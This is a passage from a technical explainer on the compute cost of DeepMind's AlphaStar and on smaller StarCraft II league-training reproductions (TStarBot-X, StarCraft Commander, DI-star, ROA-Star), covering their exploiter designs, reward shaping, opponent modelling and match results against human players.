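**Earlier versions and failures** could easily be the largest omission. At $8 an hour, the preliminary version cost about $43,000 for each agent that trained throughout its 14 days. DeepMind has not said how many other leagues it ran, how many of them failed or how much it spent on choosing settings such as the learning rate.

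**Staff.** The paper lists 42 authors, 20 of them as equal contributors. If 20 people worked on AlphaStar full-time at an assumed $250,000 a year each, they would have cost $5 million a year, about as much as renting the hardware for the final run.

A group that copies AlphaStar can avoid many of these costs because DeepMind has already found a design that works, so the $4 million to $6 million figure is closer to the cost of repeating AlphaStar than of developing it. The group would probably still have some failed attempts, because DeepMind released pseudocode and settings but no working training system.

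### Expensive for whom?

The closest comparison from the same period is OpenAI Five, which OpenAI trained to play Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five. Han and colleagues report that it used 1,536 graphics processors (GPUs) and 172,800 CPU cores. AlphaStar's 384 boards also contained 1,536 chips, but AlphaStar used less than a third as many CPU cores. Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI Five took 6.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, about 60% of its estimate for AlphaStar. The two projects were therefore similar in size, although OpenAI Five played with simplified rules and a restricted choice of characters.

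OpenAI also trained a second version, called Rerun, which Epoch lists at 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, a fifth of the original. This suggests that a large project can take much less compute the second time, after the researchers have settled on a design.

Epoch's figures also show how much training runs have grown since then. GPT-3 and GPT-4 are OpenAI language models, and the Grok models come from Elon Musk's company xAI.

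| System | Published | Training computation (FLOP) | Compared with AlphaStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five | 2019 | 6.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 0.6 times |
| AlphaStar | 2019 | 1.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 1 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 3 times |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 190 times |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 3,200 times |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 4,500 times |

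AlphaStar's training run was one of the largest anyone had carried out as of 2019, but it was tiny by the standards of the leading AI companies in 2025. Assuming Grok 4's training took 100 days, its hardware would have performed as many operations as AlphaStar's whole league in about half an hour to an hour, depending on which estimate for AlphaStar is right.

The gap has probably widened since. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows four to five times a year. If that rate has continued since Grok 4, the largest runs of late 2026 would, by extrapolation, use around 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, or 20,000 to 40,000 times as much as AlphaStar.

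Training AlphaStar still takes a very large amount of compute for a university group. The V100, a GPU that many research groups used in 2019, peaks at 125 teraFLOP/s for this kind of work. At 30% utilisation, one V100 would need about 170 years to perform 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, and eight would need more than 20 years. Newer GPUs are several times faster, but a group with only a few would still need years.

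Running the games is a separate obstacle. Based on the 1,100-year estimate, each of AlphaStar's CPU cores ran about 2.2 seconds of play per second of real time. At that rate, a 16-core workstation would need over 30 years to play one agent's share of the games, however good its GPU. A cheaper system therefore has to learn from fewer games as well as do less computation, unless it learns only from replays and doesn't need to play games.

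Almost all of this cost is in training. On Battle.net, each finished agent ran on a single high-end consumer GPU, and the preliminary agents also needed only one desktop GPU. Anyone with the trained weights could therefore have played against AlphaStar at home. DeepMind did not release them, so groups that wanted an agent of similar strength had to train their own.

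## Smaller leagues: TStarBot-X, StarCraft Commander and DI-star

Three Chinese companies built smaller versions of AlphaStar's league: Tencent's TStarBot-X, inspir.ai's StarCraft Commander (SCC) and SenseTime's DI-star. All three kept AlphaStar's two stages, imitation and then league training, but limited the task to one race playing against itself. In a small league, exploiters, which repeatedly restart from the imitation policy, have too little time to become a threat to a main agent that has trained for weeks. AlphaStar's budget was large enough to mostly hide this problem, but the three companies had to solve it.

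### A small copy of AlphaStar's league

Han and colleagues at Tencent began by copying AlphaStar as closely as their resources allowed. They trained a policy to imitate 309,571 games of Zerg against Zerg. Then they set up a league of one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters on a single map, Kairos Junction. The agents kept getting stronger, but within five days the league had narrowed to a few strategies.

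Part of the trouble was that Tencent's machines trained exploiters slowly. An AlphaStar main exploiter can train for four billion steps, or about a day, before it has to reset. Tencent's machines needed more than ten days to run that many steps. When Han and colleagues shortened the training period, the exploiters were too weak to catch up with the main agent, and they fell further behind as it kept training.

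Tencent's exploiters also started from a weaker imitation policy. Han and colleagues say AlphaStar's imitation policy played at the level of Diamond, the league below Master, while their own lost some games to players in Platinum, the league below Diamond. They suspect that their smaller network and Zerg-only replays were responsible.

The choice of race also made things harder, because Zerg against Zerg offers fewer workable strategies than most match-ups. Han and colleagues counted the units in AlphaStar's published games against humans and found that its Zerg agent made only Roaches, Zerglings, Ravagers and Queens against other Zerg players. AlphaStar had a far larger budget, so a shortage of computation cannot fully explain narrow play. The fading of the exploiters is not peculiar to Zerg, since Huang and colleagues later saw it in their own copy of AlphaStar's league, which played Protoss.

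Han and colleagues also concluded from the declining success of AlphaStar's main exploiters that the computation used to train them would have been better used elsewhere. DeepMind took the same decline as a sign that the main agents had become robust. Both interpretations can be right, since the opponent of an exploiter that almost never wins may be robust and also learn very little from playing it.

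### Four changes to the league

Tencent's first change was to give exploiters different starting points. Han and colleagues trained the imitation policy further on six subsets of the replays, each built around one unit or plan: Hydralisks, Lurkers, Mutalisks, the Nydus Network (tunnels that carry an army across the map), Roaches that move underground, and an immediate attack with workers. A "specific exploiter" starts from one of these six models and stays close to it. An exploiter that starts from the Mutalisk model already uses Mutalisks, so it only has to learn to beat the main agent with them.

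The next change let exploiters keep some of their progress. An "evolutionary exploiter" does not reset to the imitation policy. It continues from whichever earlier exploiter of its kind does best against the main agent. In trials, this could fill the league with several strong exploiters that all used much the same attack, which upset the main agent's value function. Han and colleagues therefore designed an adaptive version, which continues from an earlier exploiter that is slightly weaker than the main agent. It considers only saved exploiters that no later one has already continued from, and only those that beat the main agent in 20% to 50% of games. One of their examples runs as follows:

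1. Exploiter 1 finishes its training period with a win rate between 20% and 50%, so exploiter 2 continues from it.
2. Exploiter 2 finishes above 50%. No other saved exploiter qualifies, so exploiter 3 starts again from the imitation model.
3. The main agent improves in the meantime. Exploiter 2 now beats it in 48% of games and exploiter 3 in 40%, so exploiter 4 continues from exploiter 2, the closer to 50%.

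This gives the main agent a steady supply of opponents near its own level, and several lines of attack can develop side by side.

Rule-guided policy search, the third change, adds hand-written knowledge. Some decisions matter a great deal but come up perhaps once in a game of thousands of steps, so an agent needs an enormous number of games to learn them from wins and losses. Han and colleagues wrote six rules for such moments. For example, an agent that sees Lurkers, which attack from underground, should make an Overseer, a flying unit that can detect them. An agent that sees aircraft should put up a building that leads to anti-air units. When a rule applies, training adds a penalty

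KL( π<sub>expert</sub> ‖ π<sub>θ</sub> )

where π<sub>expert</sub> gives the rule's action a high probability and π<sub>θ</sub> is the agent's policy. At all other times the penalty is zero. If the rule names one action with certainty and the agent gives that action a 1% probability, the penalty is 4.6, and it falls to 0.69 once the probability reaches 50%. The rules only steer exploration. Reinforcement learning can still refine what the agent does afterwards, or partly override a rule that loses games.

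The last change concerns the policy that the main agent has to stay close to. AlphaStar penalises its agents throughout training for departing from the imitation policy. That works if the imitation policy is good, but Tencent's was weak, and Han and colleagues argue that tying the main agent to it held the agent back. They added a second penalty,

KL( π<sub>t−1</sub> ‖ π<sub>t</sub> )

where π<sub>t</sub> is the current policy and π<sub>t−1</sub> is the copy saved at the end of the previous training period, about 12 hours earlier. They call the method divergence-augmented policy optimization (DAPO). The agent still can't change too abruptly, but the policy it has to resemble improves along with it. The penalty applies only to the first four minutes of each game.

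### Which changes helped

Han and colleagues tested the changes by adding them one after another to a league and training each version for seven days on their full hardware. They compared the leagues by relative population performance (RPP), the measure DeepMind had used, with the small AlphaStar copy as the reference.

The new exploiters clearly improved the main agents, although the league as a whole scored only slightly higher. Han and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. In the first week the main agent is still weak, so ordinary exploiters can keep up with it. Each new exploiter also had only 8 GPUs, while each exploiter in the AlphaStar copy had 16. The rules added a small further gain, and the DAPO penalty produced a large gain in both comparisons.

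Han and colleagues switched on DAPO after day 42 of the 57-day main training run, and all the agents became much stronger. This was not a controlled test, but it agrees with the seven-day result. The biggest measured improvement therefore came from changing the penalty, with the league's roster unchanged. Han and colleagues always tested DAPO on top of their other changes, so its effect on AlphaStar's original mix of exploiters is unknown.

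Han and colleagues found an improvement that took less compute and came before league training. Most human actions in the game are routine, so an agent learning to imitate them sees few examples of rare but important ones. During training, they sampled waiting and ordinary right-clicks less often and rare actions up to ten times more often. This raised the imitation policy's win rate against the built-in Elite AI from 68% to 85%, and extra training on 1,500 games by highly rated players raised it to 90%.

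Tencent also shrank the network to 20 million weights, a seventh of AlphaStar's. Most of the reduction came from the value function. AlphaStar's processes the opponent's full observations, while Tencent's receives a short list of facts about the opponent, such as unit counts and finished upgrades. DeepMind's experiments had shown how much a value function gains from hidden information, and Tencent's value function keeps some of that information at about a thirtieth of the size of AlphaStar's.

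### How much computation TStarBot-X saved

TStarBot-X used orders of magnitude less computation than AlphaStar by some measures but not others. Its final run used 144 V100 GPUs (96 for learning and 48 for choosing actions) and 13,440 CPU cores. Each learning GPU processed 210 steps per second, of which 43 were new, so the agents learned from each step about five times, compared with twice for AlphaStar.

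| | AlphaStar, whole league | AlphaStar, one race | TStarBot-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in training | 12 | 4 | 9 |
| Steps learned from per second | 599,000 | 200,000 | 20,200 |
| New steps per second | 300,000 | 100,000 | 4,100 |
| CPU cores | 50,400 | 16,800 | 13,440 |
| Peak speed of the TPUs or GPUs (petaFLOP/s) | 161 | 54 | 18 |
| Days | 44 | 44 | 57 |

Han and colleagues report that TStarBot-X learned from data at 1/30 of AlphaStar's rate and generated new data at 1/73, ratios explained by the first two columns of speeds. They add that the comparison is not straightforward because AlphaStar learned three races on four maps. Compared with AlphaStar's agents for one race, the ratios are about 1/10 and 1/24.

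TStarBot-X's hardware was much closer in size to AlphaStar's. At peak speed, its GPUs were a ninth as fast as all of AlphaStar's TPUs and a third as fast as those for one race. It also ran for longer and had nearly as many CPU cores as AlphaStar used for one race. Assuming a V100 costs $2.50 an hour and a CPU core costs one to five cents an hour, the 57 days would have cost $0.7 million to $1.4 million. That is less than the $1.3 million to $2.0 million for one of AlphaStar's races, but not by orders of magnitude.

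TStarBot-X also used its hardware less efficiently, so its smaller budget explains only part of the gap in learning speed. A V100 has more than twice the peak speed of one of AlphaStar's TPU cores, and Tencent's network was a seventh of the size of AlphaStar's, yet each GPU processed only about half as many steps as a TPU core. *Minimax Exploiter* overstates the saving because it lists 500,000 CPUs for AlphaStar, ten times the correct number.

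### TStarBot-X against people

Four players tested TStarBot-X, all playing Zerg. It beat two Master players 11–0 and 13–0, but these results are weak evidence because their usual races were Protoss and Terran. Its games against two Grandmasters are stronger evidence because both normally played Zerg. It beat an American Grandmaster 3–0 and 4–0 on separate dates, and a Grandmaster ranked in the top 50 on the Korean or Chinese server 4–1.

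That makes 35 wins in 36 games, and 11 in 12 against Grandmasters. The Grandmaster games were against only two players, and 11 wins in 12 are consistent with a true win rate anywhere from about 60% to nearly 100%. Still, AlphaStar's Zerg agent won 18 of its 30 games on Battle.net, so TStarBot-X did well.

It also had an easier task than AlphaStar, because it played one match-up on one map and could see everything outside the fog without moving a camera. Han and colleagues didn't limit how fast it could act, but that seems to have mattered little. On average it acted about 10% more slowly than AlphaStar's Zerg agent, and its peak rate was about half as high. Network and processing delays added 134 to 179 milliseconds to its reactions.

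The Grandmasters praised its economy and its varied strategies. Its strategies also varied in tests against its own league, where it made many Hydralisks against Mutalisks and more Overseers against Lurkers. The one Grandmaster who beat it said it was bad at multitasking and at coping with an opponent who multitasked. TLO had noticed a similar weakness in AlphaStar.

### StarCraft Commander

inspir.ai developed StarCraft Commander (SCC) around the time of AlphaStar's January 2019 announcement, before the team knew most of the details of the Grandmaster version. Visitors to NeurIPS 2019, a machine learning conference, could play against SCC agents of several skill levels (Wang and Peng, 2019, *SCC*). The full paper, *SCC* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2021), describes how inspir.ai trained the system to play Terran against Terran on the map Triton.

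#### Fewer replays, better chosen

SCC provides some of the best evidence on how many human games an AlphaStar-like system needs. Wang and colleagues had 105,034 replays by players rated above 4,300 MMR, about a ninth of AlphaStar's collection. They trained the same network once on all of these replays, once on 15,579 of them and once on 4,638. All three policies peaked at a win rate slightly over 70% against the Elite AI, but the one trained on the smallest set soon got worse, probably because it began memorising its replays.

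The players' skill mattered more than the number of games. With 17,173 replays from players above 5,300 MMR, the win rate peaked at about 85%, roughly ten points higher than with a similar number of replays from the wider group. The full collection became more useful when the network learned from a larger batch of examples in each update. Wang and colleagues trained their final policy on all the replays with large batches, then on 3,458 winning games from players above 5,500 MMR. It beat the Elite AI in over 97% of games.

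AlphaStar's imitation policy did about as well with far more replays, so a group working on one race can probably do without most of them. However, the Elite AI is a weak test, and Wang and colleagues did not run a league from the 4,638-replay policy. Their experiment therefore does not show whether the larger collection helps later by supplying more varied strategies.

#### A smaller network

SCC simplified its network mostly by removing detail that turned out not to matter. Halving the map's width and height to 64 × 64 cut the data for each step almost in half, with practically no loss in imitation performance. One simple layer replaced a stack of sixteen blocks that AlphaStar uses to choose the type of action.

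Wang and colleagues put some of what they saved into how SCC handles units. SCC processes its own units, the enemy's units and neutral objects in three separate groups that can exchange information. It also learns a different way of choosing a target for each type of action, since a repair order should go to a damaged friendly unit and an attack order to a nearby enemy unit.

The policy and the value function share most of a network with 49 million weights. Sharing saves memory, but apparently means the value function does not use the opponent's observations.

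#### Branching from the main agent

As the league improved, Wang and colleagues ran into the same difficulty as Tencent, with exploiters taking longer and longer to train from the imitation policy. Their solution, "agent branching", starts a new agent as a copy of the current main agent and pushes it towards a particular human strategy:

1. Ask the main agent to follow various values of z, the summary of a human game, and play it against itself without a z. Its win rate ranges from 35% to 65%, depending on the plan.
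2. Choose a z, for example the one with the highest win rate.
3. Copy the main agent, and reward the copy both for winning and for following that z closely.

The copy can already play, so it only has to specialise. Wang and colleagues give the example of the Reaper rush, an early raid by Terran soldiers who can jump up cliffs. Exploiters rewarded only for winning rarely learned to do it well. Branching produced strong Reaper rushers, and the main agent learned a defence that also worked against people.

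However, a copy probably inherits some of the main agent's habits and blind spots, which AlphaStar's resets avoid. Wang and colleagues tried to keep their league varied by starting three main agents at different times. The first started from the imitation policy and trained for 58 days. The second started from the same policy about 15 days later and caught up in roughly another 15 days. The third branched off from the first and trained for only 15 days. All three finished more than 1,500 Elo points above the imitation policy. The second agent's quick progress suggests that later agents train faster in a league full of strong opponents, but Wang and colleagues published no comparison of leagues with and without branching.

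#### Hardware and results

Each SCC agent trained on about 1,000 simultaneous games, a sixteenth of AlphaStar's number, and learned from 800 steps per second, about a sixtieth of AlphaStar's rate. Wang and colleagues say that SCC used an order of magnitude less computation than AlphaStar. This is plausible, but nobody can check it properly because they do not give the total number of GPUs. They also compare SCC's 30 years of play per agent with 200 years for AlphaStar, but that figure is for the preliminary version. The Grandmaster agents had around 1,100 years each, so the comparison understates how much less play SCC used.

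SCC played five games against each of four players as training went on:

| Opponent | MMR | Day of training | SCC's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 3,800 | 23 | 5–0 |
| Master | 5,000 | 30 | 4–1 |
| Grandmaster | 5,500 | 39 | 3–2 |
| Grandmaster | 5,200 | 47 | 5–0 |

On 21 June 2020, StarCraft Commander beat two Chinese professionals, TIME and TooDming, 2–0 each in best-of-three matches at a live event. In the first match it built a large force of Vikings, a Terran aircraft, and fought with them on the ground. People seldom do this, but according to Wang and colleagues some players later adopted the tactic.

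Wang and colleagues write that SCC won all its matches. It won every series, but lost three of its 24 games. The finished version played only four games against professionals, and a program with an even chance in each game would win all four about 6% of the time. SCC chose one of its main agents at random for each test game, which makes it harder for an opponent to learn its habits.

SCC generalised surprisingly well beyond the match-up it trained on. Its league played only Terran against Terran on Triton, but the final agent won at least 96% of its games against the strongest cheating AI with every opposing race and on two other maps, one of which it had never trained on at any stage. Before league training, the imitation policy had won between 8% and 38% of these games. Wang and colleagues did not test whether the skill would carry over to games against strong human Protoss and Zerg players.

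#### Was SCC too fast?

Huang and colleagues object that SCC had no limit on its actions per minute (APM), and say that it was faster than humans "by a large margin". Wang and colleagues had described its speed as comparable to that of top players. During training, SCC's average rose from 250 to about 400 APM, and its peak from under 600 to just under 1,000. Wang and colleagues point out that SCC could not act continuously, because processing took about 100 milliseconds and it waited another 420 milliseconds on average between observations. They also report that TIME and TooDming were more impressed by its economy and constant harassment than by its unit control, which the players thought could improve.

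The average is less worrying than it looks. A wait of 420 milliseconds between actions allows at most 143 agent actions per minute, or 12 in five seconds. AlphaStar's limit on Battle.net was 22 in five seconds. The game's counter can record one agent action as three, so 143 actions could appear as about 400. MaNa averaged 390 in his matches with AlphaStar.

The peaks are a more serious concern. SCC's peak was not vastly higher than the 755 APM that AlphaStar's Terran agent reached even with its limit, but the professionals that Korzekwa studied usually peaked at 200 to 350 APM in combat. If SCC came near 1,000 during battles, it had the same kind of advantage that critics found in the 2018 version of AlphaStar. Wang and colleagues do not say when the peaks occurred. SCC also used the wide map view of the 2018 version, so its wins over professionals are weaker evidence of good decisions than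 the scores suggest.

### DI-star

SenseTime's DI-star has the best-documented software of the three, but there is less documentation of how well it plays than for the other two. The company published the code, a training guide and trained agents, all for Zerg against Zerg.

The guide, *guidance to small scale training*, describes a run much larger than its title suggests. Imitation learning used 160,000 replays from players above 4,000 MMR and took two days on 56 A100 GPUs. The policy then beat the Elite AI in 87% of games, and 97% after further training on 7,000 replays from better players. The league used 128 A100s and about 10,000 CPU cores to train four agents.

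According to the guide, league training took two months and 2.2 million updates. At the stated 1.5 seconds per update, those updates would take only 38 days, close to the five weeks that SenseTime (2022) announced for 100 million games. The two months may include interruptions.

DI-star was not much smaller than the part of AlphaStar it reproduced. Its 128 A100s each peak at 312 teraFLOP/s for this kind of work, which comes to about 40 petaFLOP/s in total, three-quarters of what AlphaStar used for one race. Its four agents together learned from about 33,000 steps per second, a sixth of the rate of AlphaStar's four agents for one race. DI-star used newer and cheaper chips, so it is better evidence that AlphaStar's approach became more affordable over time than that a league can work with far less computation.

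DI-star's developers made some of the same changes as the other two teams. They gave the value function only the most important facts about the opponent, which let each GPU handle six sequences at once instead of four. They replaced one of AlphaStar's two league exploiters with an "expert exploiter" that follows hand-picked strategies, such as Mutalisks. Late in training, they began resetting exploiters to an earlier copy of the main agent instead of the imitation policy, because exploiters that restarted from the imitation policy could hardly ever catch up. They credit TStarBot-X for this idea. All three teams came to the same conclusion about resets, but none ran a clean experiment on it.

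Other changes were specific to Zerg. Training against Zerg led to early games full of simple rushes, so the developers removed defensive buildings from the plan z and let the agent build them when needed. They also let the agent drop its plan once a game had lasted longer than the human game the plan came from, which helped it recover when an early rush failed.

DI-star may well be as strong as its developers believe, but they have published no match record to show it. In the project's own description, copied on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the imitation policy is equal to a Diamond player and the final agents to "master or grandmaster". The description links to a video of games against Harstem, a professional player, but gives no score. SenseTime announced "parity" with top professionals in several games, also without scores, and quoted Zhou Hang, an eight-time Chinese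 champion who was by then one of its managers. SenseTime concedes in a separate article that AI performance in StarCraft II varies a lot with the race.

### Cheaper exploiters in another game

The three companies made exploiters cheaper by giving them a better start. *Minimax Exploiter*, a 2023 paper from McGill University and the game company Ubisoft, tries to make them learn faster. An exploiter normally finds out whether its actions were good only when the game ends. But it trains against a frozen main agent, and that agent has already learned to estimate its own prospects. The researchers use these estimates as an immediate reward:

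R<sub>minimax</sub> = R − αγ max<sub>a</sub> Q<sub>main</sub>(s<sub>t+1</sub>, a)

R is the ordinary reward, Q<sub>main</sub> is the main agent's estimate of how well it will do from the next situation if it takes action a, γ is a discount close to 1, and α is a small weight. At the end of a game only R applies. The exploiter therefore gets a higher reward when it puts the main agent in a position where Q<sub>main</sub> is low. The researchers also shift the extra term so it is never positive, because otherwise an exploiter could collect rewards by dragging out a game it was winning.

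They tested this in duels in For Honor, a sword-fighting game, with one machine running the games and two GPUs. In 100 hours, the method produced 16 exploiters that beat the main agent at least 85% of the time, compared with 13 for ordinary exploiters. The main agent that trained against them won 80% of 1,000 duels against the main agent from the ordinary league. That comparison used the best of several runs for each method, so it may overstate the advantage. In a simple boxing game, a plain reward for each punch worked better.

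Nobody has shown that this helps in StarCraft II. The For Honor agents choose among 36 actions and can always see their opponent. A StarCraft exploiter often wins with an attack that the main agent has never faced, which is when the main agent's estimates are least reliable. If the main agent doesn't recognise hidden buildings near its base as a threat, its estimate stays high and the exploiter gets no early credit for them. Producing 16 exploiters in the time it takes to produce 13 would also do very little to make up for TStarBot-X's shorter training. Its exploiters had at most 153 million steps in a training period, one twenty-sixth of the limit for AlphaStar's main exploiters.

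### How hard the tests were

The checklist from AlphaStar's matches shows how much easier these systems' tests were than the one on Battle.net.

| Question | TStarBot-X | SCC | DI-star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which races? | Zerg against Zerg | Terran against Terran | Zerg against Zerg |
| Which maps? | One | One | Seven in training, later three; none named for its matches |
| What does the agent see? | The whole map, except under fog | The whole map, except under fog | Not stated |
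| How fast can it act? | No set limit; slower than AlphaStar in practice | No set limit; about 400 APM on average, peaks just under 1,000 | Not stated |
| How strong are the opponents? | Two Masters off their usual race, two Grandmasters | Diamond to Grandmaster, two professionals | Professionals |
| How many games? | 36 | 24 | No scores published |
| Blind or repeated? | Opponents knew; 3 to 13 games in a row | Opponents knew; 2 to 5 games in a row | Opponents knew |

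In one respect, TStarBot-X and SCC faced a harder test than AlphaStar did on Battle.net, because their opponents knew they were playing a program and could adjust between games. inspir.ai also asked some of SCC's opponents to try "cheese" (risky surprise attacks). However, most series were too short for a player to learn much. The Master players found no weakness in TStarBot-X in 11 and 13 games, but they were playing a race they did not specialise in.

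The results suggest only that a league with roughly a third of the peak hardware AlphaStar used for one race can produce an agent that plays without a camera and beats Grandmasters in one match-up on one map. No direct comparison with AlphaStar exists, because DeepMind never released its agents. Tencent and SenseTime released theirs, so anyone with a suitable GPU could still test them in a long series against strong Zerg players, which neither system has played.

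## Predicting the opponent's strategy: ROA-Star

Tencent returned to the problem of fading exploiters with ROA-Star (short for "robust and opponent-aware"), which Huang and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2023. TStarBot-X had given its exploiters better starting points. ROA-Star also gives most of its exploiters a particular strategy to learn. Unlike AlphaStar and the smaller leagues, it has a network that explicitly predicts what the opponent is hiding in the fog of war.

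ROA-Star plays only Protoss against Protoss, on the map Kairos Junction. Its league has one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters, as AlphaStar's did for each race. All four start from a policy trained for five days to imitate 120,938 replays from players above 4,100 MMR. That policy beat the built-in Elite AI in 90% of games.

### Exploiters with a target

AlphaStar's exploiters can try any strategy that might win, but they succeed less often as the main agent improves. Huang and colleagues narrowed the search to 193 varied strategies by extracting the strategy statistic z from every replay, grouping similar build orders and sampling equally from the groups.

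The main agent practises these strategies much as AlphaStar's did. For each strategy, the league keeps running averages of the main agent's win rate and of the edit distance between the build order the agent was given and the one it carried out. Both are needed because a low win rate could mean either that the strategy is bad or that the agent didn't follow it.

An exploiter draws one of three configurations each time it resets:

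| Configuration | Chance | Starts from | Strategy to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditioned | 20% | Imitation policy | None, as in AlphaStar |
| Exploitative | 30% | Current main agent | One of the 10% with which the main agent wins most |
| Explorative | 50% | Imitation policy | One of the 15% that the main agent carries out least accurately |

The exploiter practices only one strategy until its next reset. An exploitative exploiter already plays as well as the main agent and can choose from about 19 strong strategies. It refines details such as unit control until it outplays the main agent. SCC's branching worked in a similar way. An explorative exploiter tries to surprise the main agent by using a strategy that agent has neglected.

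Neglected plans are hard to learn from AlphaStar's pseudo-reward. In the Proxy Stargate, for example, a Protoss player secretly builds a Stargate, which produces aircraft, away from home and attacks with Void Rays. The version Huang and colleagues used has 17 items, including one Stargate and four Void Rays. An exploiter that never builds the Stargate, and so has no Void Rays, can still get the other 12 items right. Its edit distance would be only 5, so it would collect much of the reward without learning the attack.

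Explorative exploiters therefore get a "curricular" reward, which counts correct items in order and stops at the first mistake. In this example, the exploiter gets credit for the five items before the Stargate and nothing more until it builds one. An extra loss term pushes it towards the item it missed:

L<sub>sg</sub> = −log π(missed item | observations, z)

This is the imitation learning loss, with the missed item in place of a human's action. It applies only when the agent is choosing what to produce, so it doesn't interfere with fighting.

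Huang and colleagues tried this on six neglected strategies, training for 400 million steps on each. They measured how often an exploiter produced the last item on the list after getting all the earlier ones right. The rate was zero for all six strategies with AlphaStar's pseudo-reward, and between 50% and 80% with the new reward and loss.

This is strong evidence that explorative exploiters learn plans that AlphaStar's method would miss in the same time. But these plans all come from human replays, so finding strategies that people don't play falls mostly to the unconditioned exploiters, which get only a fifth of the resets.

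### Inferring what the fog hides

The opponent model has two parts. An encoder summarises what the agent has seen so far of the opponent's army, buildings and technology as a list of numbers, h<sub>t</sub>. A decoder uses h<sub>t</sub> to predict what the agent can't see: how many of each unit and building the opponent has, what it is researching, and whether important buildings are in its own base or hidden elsewhere. Huang and colleagues trained both parts in half a day on the human replays, where the true values, y<sub>t</sub>, are known.

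The loss is that of a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses data into a small random summary:

L<sub>om</sub> = −E[ log p<sub>θ</sub>(y<sub>t</sub> | h<sub>t</sub>) ] + β KL( q<sub>φ</sub>(h<sub>t</sub> | o<sub>≤t</sub>) ‖ N(0, 1) )

The encoder, q<sub>φ</sub>, takes the observations up to time t, written o<sub>≤t</sub>, and produces a mean μ and a spread σ for each number in h<sub>t</sub>. During training, each number is drawn from the bell curve with that mean and spread. E is the average over such draws.

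**The prediction term**, −log p<sub>θ</sub>(y<sub>t</sub> | h<sub>t</sub>), penalises wrong answers in the same way. Most answers in StarCraft are easy to predict, since at any moment the opponent lacks most buildings and is researching almost nothing. Huang and colleagues therefore give the rare cases more influence on training by using focal loss, which multiplies the penalty by (1 − p)<sup>γ</sup>, where p is the probability given to the true answer. With γ = 2, a common choice, an easy answer at p = 0.95 gets 1/400 of its normal penalty, while a hard one at p = 0.1 keeps 81%.

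**The KL term** penalizes the encoder for summarizing different situations differently. For each number in the summary, the penalty is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). This is zero if the encoder outputs the standard bell curve (μ = 0, σ = 1) whatever it has seen, and 2.3 if it outputs μ = 2 and σ = 0.5. The encoder therefore separates two situations only if doing so improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty, which is weighted by β.

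On 3,000 human replays kept out of training, the model scored a mean average precision of 0.73 for technologies under research and 0.75 for hidden buildings. Average precision measures how well a model ranks true cases above false ones, not the percentage of correct answers, which would be high even for a model that always answered "no". Random guessing scores about the event's frequency, or 0.02 for something true 2% of the time, so 0.73 is good for rare events. These games were between humans, though, and Huang and colleagues don't report how well the model predicts opponents in the league.

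After this training, Huang and colleagues froze the encoder and gave its summary to every agent in the league as an extra input. Freezing preserves what the encoder learned about human strategies, but also prevents it from learning about new strategies that emerge in the league.

### A reward for scouting

A prediction is only as good as the information behind it, and AlphaStar rarely scouted. ROA-Star pays its agents for finding things out. During training, the program knows what the opponent really has, so it can measure how wrong the opponent model is:

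H(t) = −Σ<sub>i</sub> y<sub>t</sub><sup>(i)</sup> log P<sub>t</sub><sup>(i)</sup>

Here P<sub>t</sub><sup>(i)</sup> is the probability that the model gives to answer i, and y<sub>t</sub><sup>(i)</sup> is 1 for the true answers and 0 for the rest. Every 30 seconds of the game, the agent receives

r = max( H(t) − H(t<sub>min</sub>), 0 )

where t<sub>min</sub> is the moment in the next 30 seconds when H was lowest.

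Suppose the model only has to predict whether the opponent has a Dark Shrine, a building needed to train invisible soldiers called Dark Templar, and the opponent does have one. At 4:00 the model gives this a 20% probability, so H is 1.61. At 4:15 a scout finds the building, the probability rises to 90% and H drops to 0.11. The reward is 1.61 − 0.11 = 1.50, even if H rises again by 4:30. If the agent never scouts and H rises to 2.0, the reward is zero.

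The agent is not penalized when its predictions get worse, because the opponent's position gets harder to predict as a game goes on, however well the agent scouts. An agent could therefore, in principle, collect more reward by losing track of its opponent and finding it again. It also earns reward when the opponent reveals itself by attacking. Huang and colleagues report neither as a problem, and their tests suggest that the reward works as intended. In 2,000 games against an agent trained without the opponent model and scouting reward, an agent trained with both discovered new buildings much sooner.

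### Five-day experiments

To test the additions, Huang and colleagues built their own copy of AlphaStar's league, added one component at a time and trained each version for five days on the same hardware. They played the main agents from all versions against one another, 100 games per pair. The table gives each final main agent's lowest win rate against any opponent.

| League | Worst-case win rate |
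|---|---|
| Copy of AlphaStar | 6% |
| With exploiters that follow randomly chosen strategies | 12% |
| With opponent modelling | 19% |
| With exploitative and explorative exploiters | 21% |
| ROA-Star (opponent modelling and the new exploiters) | 50% |

Each addition helped, and both together helped far more than either alone. Choosing the exploiters' strategies carefully also beat choosing them at random. With 100 games per pair, the difference between 19% and 21% is too small to distinguish from chance, but the jump to 50% is far too large to be luck in the matches. Luck in training could still explain part of the jump, since Huang and colleagues appear to have trained each version only once.

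They also trained four opponents that each always follow one plan:

| Opponent's plan | Copy of AlphaStar | With opponent modelling |
|---|---|---|
| Void Ray attack | 54% | 60% |
| Hidden Dark Shrine | 50% | 56% |
| Blink Stalkers | 22% | 52% |
| Disruptor attack | 48% | 58% |

Blink lets Stalkers, which are basic Protoss soldiers, teleport short distances. Against Blink Stalkers, the agent with opponent modelling opened more often with a Robotics Facility. Against Dark Templar, it built more Photon Cannons, which can detect them. If each figure comes from 100 games, the gain of 30 points against Blink Stalkers is more than four standard errors, which is strong evidence, but a gain of six points is within the range of chance. The evidence for the other three strategies is therefore only suggestive.

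The agent "with opponent modelling" had both the encoder's summary and the scouting reward, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The agent may have benefited mostly from scouting more, and might have done nearly as well without the predictions.

A predictor can also help in training without being much use in a match. Petran and Edelkamp (2026), in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, separated these effects in a small game in which two agents race for food on a foggy 11 × 11 grid. Their network outputs a map of where the opponent is probably heading. After training, they blanked out that map and measured what the agent lost:

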